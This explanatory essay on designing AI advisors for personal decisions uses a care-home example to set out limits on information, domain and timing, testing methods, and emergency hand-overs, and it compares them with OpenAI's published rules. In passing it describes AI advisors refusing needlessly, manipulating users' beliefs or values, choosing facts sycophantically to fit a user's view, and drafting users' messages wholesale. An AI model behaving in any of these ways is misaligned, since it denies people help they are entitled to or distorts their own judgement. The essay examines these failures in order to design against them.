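| Separate facts from values | Reviewers mark each sentence in a sample of answers as fact, value or mixture, and count the mixtures | Every sentence is factual, but the selection favours one side |
| Cite sources | Reviewers open each source and check that it supports the claim | Users never open the sources |
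| Show how the software measured each value | Users read an answer, then say what the measure leaves out | Users see the gap but have no better measure |
| Ask for the user's view first | Testers ask the same question with opposite views and compare the facts they get | The user defends her first answer because she has written it down |
| Make any ranking conditional on stated principles | Testers change a principle and check that the order changes when it should | The user accepts whatever principles the software suggests |

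The first requirement is hard to meet because ordinary words can mix facts with judgments. For example, "understaffed" describes a care home's staffing level and also implies that it is too low. An advisor could instead write that two carers look after 30 residents at night, and leave the user to decide whether two is enough.

*Who's in Charge?* shows with an example why facts and values need separate checks. Someone has to decide whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might leave her with the false belief that the forest is degraded scrubland, or pressure her into ranking economic needs above the forest, against her own values. Or she might be clear about the facts and her values but short of time, and ask the AI to draft a public comment that then misstates her position.

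Accurate facts would not prevent that last mistake, so the information limit has to cover drafts as well as answers. In one pattern in the study, the AI wrote users' romantic messages word for word across 50 to more than 100 exchanges, and specified the emojis and how many hours to wait before sending. An advisor could help with wording and still leave the decisions to the user if it asked her what she wanted to say and left a gap for anything she had not decided.

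Sources help only people who check them. Landes and colleagues mention users who had language models write legal briefs and filed them without checking their accuracy. Someone asking about a care home late at night is unlikely to check more carefully.

Erler and Müller (2023), in *AI as IA*, want AI advisors to give a detailed justification for every recommendation. One of their worries is that a manufacturer could program an advisor to steer users towards whatever benefits the company or its partners. An advisor that only supplies information has no recommendations to justify, but a chain of care homes could still pay to appear first in its list. Such an advisor should therefore justify its selection by showing users why it included each option and whether anyone paid for its placement.

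If the software asks for the user's view first, it can sycophantically choose facts to suit that view. One remedy is to gather the facts based on the question alone and only then ask what the user thinks.

The question itself may also be too narrow. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* compares answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with the advice its author hoped to see. One of its main conclusions is that an AI should often challenge the framing of a high-stakes question. This is an informal judgement, but it fits the care-home case well. Someone who asks "care home or not?" may never have considered a live-in carer, and an advisor can mention one without recommending it.

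### Interfaces that make people think first

Asking for the user's view first is a form of *cognitive forcing*, a design that makes people think before they can see or accept advice. Other forms impose a short wait or show the advice only on request. A gentler option is a *reflection prompt*, a question such as "What would change your mind?" that the user can usually ignore.

The 2026 experiments on moral advice suggest that recording one's own judgement before seeing the advice offers limited protection against its influence. Participants in the last AdviceAI experiment and in Wolff's fourth study did this, and the advice still influenced them. Answering first may weaken the influence, but testing this would require comparing these participants with others who got the advice without answering first.

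Forcing people to think can also make their decisions worse. Take the earlier hypothetical advisor whose verdicts are right 75 percent of the time, and suppose a prompt only makes unhurried users more suspicious. They now catch 70 percent of the bad verdicts instead of 60, but reject 15 percent of the good ones instead of 10. Their share of right decisions falls from 82.5 to 81.25 percent, yet the prompt would look like a success in a trial that counted only the bad verdicts people caught. Because this advisor gives three good verdicts for every bad one, the prompt helps only if the increase in the share of bad verdicts caught is more than three times the increase in the share of good verdicts rejected.

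Prompts also take time and patience, and users who find them tiresome can switch to a chatbot without them. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) announced a very light version, a reminder during long sessions to consider taking a break. Users can press a button to keep chatting. The statement includes no figures on whether the reminder changes what people do.

Designers could match the prompt to the decision. A user who asks what a care home charges needs no prompt. If she is about to sign a contract for her father, the system could reasonably require her to write one sentence explaining why, since the delay is trivial compared with the years the contract will affect.

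Designers would also need a measure of success other than whether users took the advice. Landes and colleagues describe a proposal by Lara and Rodríguez-López to judge Socratic prompts by how much they increase the user's "argumentative productivity". The measure suits the purpose, but it would have to account for the quality of the arguments, or users could score well by producing many bad arguments for what they already wanted to do.

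### Several mentors who disagree

Prompts are meant to change how the user treats a single advisor. In *AI Moral Enhancement*, the philosophers Richard Volkman and Katleen Gabriels instead propose several AI mentors, each with the outlook of a different wisdom tradition. One might argue as the Stoic Epictetus would and another as Confucius would, and a single tradition could have rival mentors. They would debate with the user and potentially with one another. The transcript would be like a growing book that the user co-writes, edits and publishes, and the user would have the last word.

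Volkman and Gabriels arrive at this design through a dilemma. An advisor that works from the user's existing values allows for moral diversity but can't improve those values much. One that nudges everyone towards particular values might improve them, but users who don't already share those values must either do as it says or carry on as before. Volkman and Gabriels think the Socratic assistant is a step in the right direction but too bland, because the real Socrates had views of his own. They compare moral progress with science, where researchers favour their own hypotheses and rely on a diverse community to expose their biases. They add that no competent philosopher would tell a student to learn all about morality from one book.

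Their design gives mentors a point of view, so a mentor may well give a verdict, which breaks the information limit, but the user still has to decide if the mentors disagree. Wolff's third study gives this some support, since most participants followed an AI and a human when the two agreed but relied on the content of the advice when they disagreed. Having several mentors would therefore protect the user's judgement mainly on questions where the mentors disagree. Their agreement might also be weak evidence that the advice is good if they all ran on the same language model.

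Developers could test such a system by giving it cases on which the traditions are known to differ and checking that the mentors' advice differs too. A system that passes this test could still fail a user who consults only the mentor he expects to agree with him, as Sartre's young man could do with his priest. Someone also has to choose which traditions to include, so the objection that no selection is neutral still applies.

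Volkman and Gabriels accept the objection that a bewildering array of views would make moral improvement harder. They reply that philosophers are supposed to make things harder, because people become skilled by engaging with questions. They also accept that a discussion may end without an answer. Their reply suits someone who has a term to study ethics better than someone who must give a care home an answer by Friday. As they say, it is an empirical question whether the mentors would exercise people's judgement enough to improve it.

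### Requirements for the domain limit

An advisor limited to one domain should publish a scope clear enough for an outsider to predict which questions it will answer. "Decisions by relatives about care for an older person, excluding law, money and diagnosis" is better than "family matters", which is too vague. Developers can test a scope by asking people to read it and predict how the advisor will handle 50 questions, then comparing those predictions with what it does. Even when the scope is clear, users may remember the product's name and forget the exclusions.

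The advisor also has to recognise questions outside its scope, even halfway through a conversation, so testers should introduce some at that point. It is most likely to miss questions that are only partly outside its scope. If a daughter asks, "Can I sell Dad's house to pay for his care home?", her question concerns law and money as well as what she owes him. The advisor could discuss what he would have wanted for the house and refer her to someone else about the sale.

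A referral should name a person, or at least an office where someone answers. "Consult a professional" gives the user almost nothing to act on. Calling the number will show whether someone answers, but even then the referral may be useless if the first appointment is in six weeks.

Experts in the domain should set and revise the advisor's principles, and a public log should record each change, the reasons for it and any dissent. Giubilini and Savulescu's pool of moral experts could do this work, and Erler and Müller suggest that the same pool might help design a certification procedure. They report that Norway's financial sector is already introducing something similar, and they think that ethics courses and standardised tests of critical thinking suggest that certifying moral advisors is feasible. Because the experts could end up certifying their own principles, a separate panel should apply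 the procedure, and it should include people who receive care or look after a relative.

Finally, domain experts should audit real conversations, with the users' permission. They need large samples to find rare omissions. If an advisor overlooks an important person in 2 percent of conversations, a sample of 50 has about a 64 percent chance of including at least one such case, and a sample of 150 has about a 95 percent chance. Auditors still see only what users typed, so if a user never mentions that her brother lives with their father, the auditors won't know that the advisor overlooked him.

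A narrow advisor that meets all these requirements still cannot weigh one goal against another for the user. Erler and Müller think people might consult different advisors for different goals and then have to balance the advice, perhaps with a moral advisor's help. For example, a daughter who uses one advisor for her father's care and another for money must still weigh the fees against his wishes. An advisor that did this for her would break both the domain limit and the information limit.

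### Requirements for the time limit

The advisor should begin by asking whether anyone is in danger and when the user has to decide. It should also ask who set the deadline, because some deadlines can be changed. Testers can check that it asks these questions and that its answers get shorter as the available time shrinks. Users may still report a deadline when they only want the decision to be over.

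An urgency detector should look for signs that harm is close or growing, not only for signs that the user is in a hurry. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who has gone two nights without sleep, feels close to universal truths and wants the cheapest flight to Iceland tomorrow. In the reply OpenAI wants, the assistant suggests rest and a talk with a mental-health professional or someone the user trusts, instead of searching for flights.

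When the advisor detects signs of an emergency, it should hand over to an emergency service or a protocol that people agreed on beforehand. Testers can simulate the same emergency from several countries and check that the right emergency number appears each time. The hand-over fails if the user has no phone signal or the advisor doesn't recognise the emergency.

Every detector makes mistakes, and because emergencies are rare, many of its alarms will be false. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 requests are emergencies, and a detector recognises 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of other requests. It would flag 18 emergencies and 49 requests that are not emergencies.

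| Type of request | Handed over | Not handed over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Other | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 hand-overs, about 27 percent, are necessary, and this share falls if emergencies are rarer. *Who's in Charge?* found evidence of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 conversations. Vulnerability is not the same as an emergency, but if emergencies were equally rare, the same detector would make nearly 17 needless hand-overs for each necessary one.

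A stricter detector makes fewer needless hand-overs but misses more emergencies. If it flags only 1 percent of ordinary requests but recognises only 70 percent of emergencies, it makes about 10 needless hand-overs instead of 49 and misses 6 emergencies instead of 2. It does less harm overall only if a missed emergency is less than about ten times as bad as a needless hand-over. When the emergency might be a stroke, a miss is surely much worse than that, so designers should keep the more sensitive detector and make its false alarms less harmful.

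The harm from a false alarm depends mostly on what the advisor does next. Ending the conversation would deny the 49 people flagged by mistake the help they came for, while showing the emergency number and continuing would delay them by a few seconds. The advisor could also ask everyone it flags whether someone is in danger right now. Suppose 47 of the 49 answer no, and 17 of the 18 people in real emergencies answer yes. Needless hand-overs fall to 2, but the advisor misses one more emergency, so the emergency number should stay on the screen whatever the user answers.

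### A conversation about a care home

An invented conversation shows how the requirements work together. A woman asks an advisor whether she should move her father into a care home. He is 84, lives alone and has twice left the gas on. A nearby home has offered him a room. According to its opening screen, the advisor covers relatives' decisions about care for an older person, but not law, money or diagnosis.

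The advisor first asks whether he is in danger tonight and when she has to decide. He is safe because a neighbour has turned off the gas, but the home wants an answer by Friday. The advisor asks whether the home would wait longer. She rings the next morning and gets five more days.

Next the advisor asks what she thinks now, and why. She leans towards the move because she lies awake listening for the phone. The advisor saves her answer in her own words. It has already gathered facts based on her first message, so her answer doesn't affect which ones she sees. The facts include the number of night staff and the findings of the last inspection, each with a source and a date.

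She has written that her father's safety matters most. The advisor says its only safety figure is recorded falls. The home recorded 1.2 falls per resident last year, and her father fell once. The advisor adds that the home records every fall, while she knows only about those her father mentioned, and that the figure doesn't cover gas or loneliness.

Her question allowed for only two answers, so the advisor also mentions a live-in carer and a day centre. When she asks for a ranking, it first ranks the options by how many hours a day he would be alone in the building. The home comes first with none, followed by the live-in carer with two and the day centre with sixteen. If he must stay in his own house, the home is ruled out. The advisor gives her both results and asks which principle she holds. It also reminds her that she said she would never go against his wishes and asks what he thinks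 of the home, but she hasn't asked him.

She wants to text her brother that Dad is moving. The advisor drafts a message with the facts and leaves a gap for the decision. When she asks whether she can sell her father's house to pay the fees, it tells her the question is outside its scope. It gives her the name and number of an adviser at the local carers' centre and offers to help her prepare questions for the call.

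"Just tell me what to do," she writes. The advisor gives no verdict, but points out that her answers so far depend on what her father thinks once he has seen the home, which she could find out. This comes close to advice because it directs her attention, but it leaves the conclusion open.

Before they can visit, her father rings from the kitchen floor, his speech slurred. She types this into the same conversation, and the advisor replies with one line that gives the emergency number and tells her to call it, without adding anything for her to weigh.

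Months later, with her permission, a social worker and a man who cares for his wife at home review the transcript. They find that the sources were accurate and the emergency message was sent promptly. But the advisor never mentioned a two-week trial stay, which would have let her father try the home and still go back to his house. The panel adds trial stays to the options the advisor must consider.

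### OpenAI's published rules

The advisor in this conversation is a specialised product. Anyone can ask a general assistant the same questions, and OpenAI has published how it wants ChatGPT to respond.

OpenAI's August 2025 statement says that ChatGPT shouldn't answer the question "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" but should ask questions and help the user weigh pros and cons. OpenAI calls this "guiding—not deciding". The *Model Spec*, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour, includes a similar question and recommends telling the user that only they can decide.

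| Limit | OpenAI's position | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Adopts it for hard personal decisions, relaxes it elsewhere | Help the user think about a break-up without deciding for them |
| Domain | Rejects it | Discuss any permitted subject and suggest a professional where appropriate |
| Time | Rejects a ban on use in emergencies, adopts the hand-over | Give a crisis number and keep talking |

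The information limit is firmer for some subjects than for others. Each rule in the *Model Spec* has one of five levels of authority. The break-up example belongs to a rule at the highest level, which neither developers nor users can override. The rule against definitive legal, medical or financial advice is a default that developers can replace. Some recommended answers also lean one way. When a user asks whether to buy shares in a company, the assistant offers to set out the case for and against, but mentions that index funds suit most people's goals better than individual shares.

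On other subjects, the rules resemble the broad reading of the information limit. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says models should help users make their own best decisions and not steer them with an agenda. It also says models should give critical feedback when appropriate, so the assistant may point out a weak argument, as a Socratic assistant would.

OpenAI relaxes or rejects limits because it wants to give users as much freedom as is safe and feasible, and to avoid being paternalistic. It also promises people easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. A strict time limit would deny them that information when they need it most, and a strict domain limit would make ChatGPT a different product.

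Later changes move slightly towards the domain requirements. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a December 2025 update added principles for users aged 13 to 17. When credible risks arise, the assistant should encourage these users to involve parents or other trusted adults, and make clear that AI can't replace real-world care. An August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how to handle false or unsupported premises. The notes list no change to the rules on personal decisions or professional advice, but they don't include every small edit.

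OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow these rules. To check how they behave in difficult conversations, the company worked with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries to build scoring guides for long exchanges. The statement describing this work includes no scores, so it doesn't show how often ChatGPT leaves such decisions to the user. Social workers and family carers could write similar guides for a care advisor.

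*Who's in Charge?*, whose authors include researchers at Anthropic, gives a more general defence of the information limit. It holds that people have to discover their values for themselves, and that an AI that substitutes its own value judgements risks disempowering them, however good its intentions. This is a research position, not a company's rule for its chatbot. It also leaves room for exceptions, because it treats deference as harmful only when it leads people to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions that don't fit their values. On this view, someone who knowingly asks for a verdict isn't necessarily worse off for getting one.

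### Refusing someone who has no other adviser

Now suppose that it is two in the morning and the woman has no brother and no carers' centre within reach. Referring her to a professional is no use if she can't get that help. The compliance tests could make this worse, because an advisor that refused every question would pass any test that counted only answers outside its scope. Developers therefore need to count needless refusals as well.

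Bad advice is also more dangerous when she has nobody else to ask, because no one is likely to notice the mistake. Her isolation is therefore a strong reason to help her, but it does little to justify giving her a verdict. Without giving one, the advisor can still tell her what questions to ask the home, or help her work out what she would say to her father.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* makes a similar distinction in its examples. If a user asks about buying shares, the assistant may offer to set out both sides, but replying only that it isn't a financial adviser is a violation. If a user mentions suicide, the assistant should respond with sympathy, give a hotline number and stay in the conversation. Replying only that it isn't a therapist and giving the number is a violation.

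Keeping advisors out of emergencies altogether would also be hard to enforce. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) reports that people have used ChatGPT during acute crises. These people may have no one to call, or may be afraid to call. If someone answers, a crisis line helps by giving them a person to talk to.

An advisor for care decisions could follow the same approach when a question falls partly outside its scope. It can't tell the woman whether she may sell the house, but it can tell her which document to look for among her father's papers and when the nearest advice office opens. It should also warn her that nobody has tested it on legal questions. When it declines to answer, it could ask whether she has someone else to turn to. Developers could then review the conversations of people who said no to learn whom the advisor's limits are hurting.
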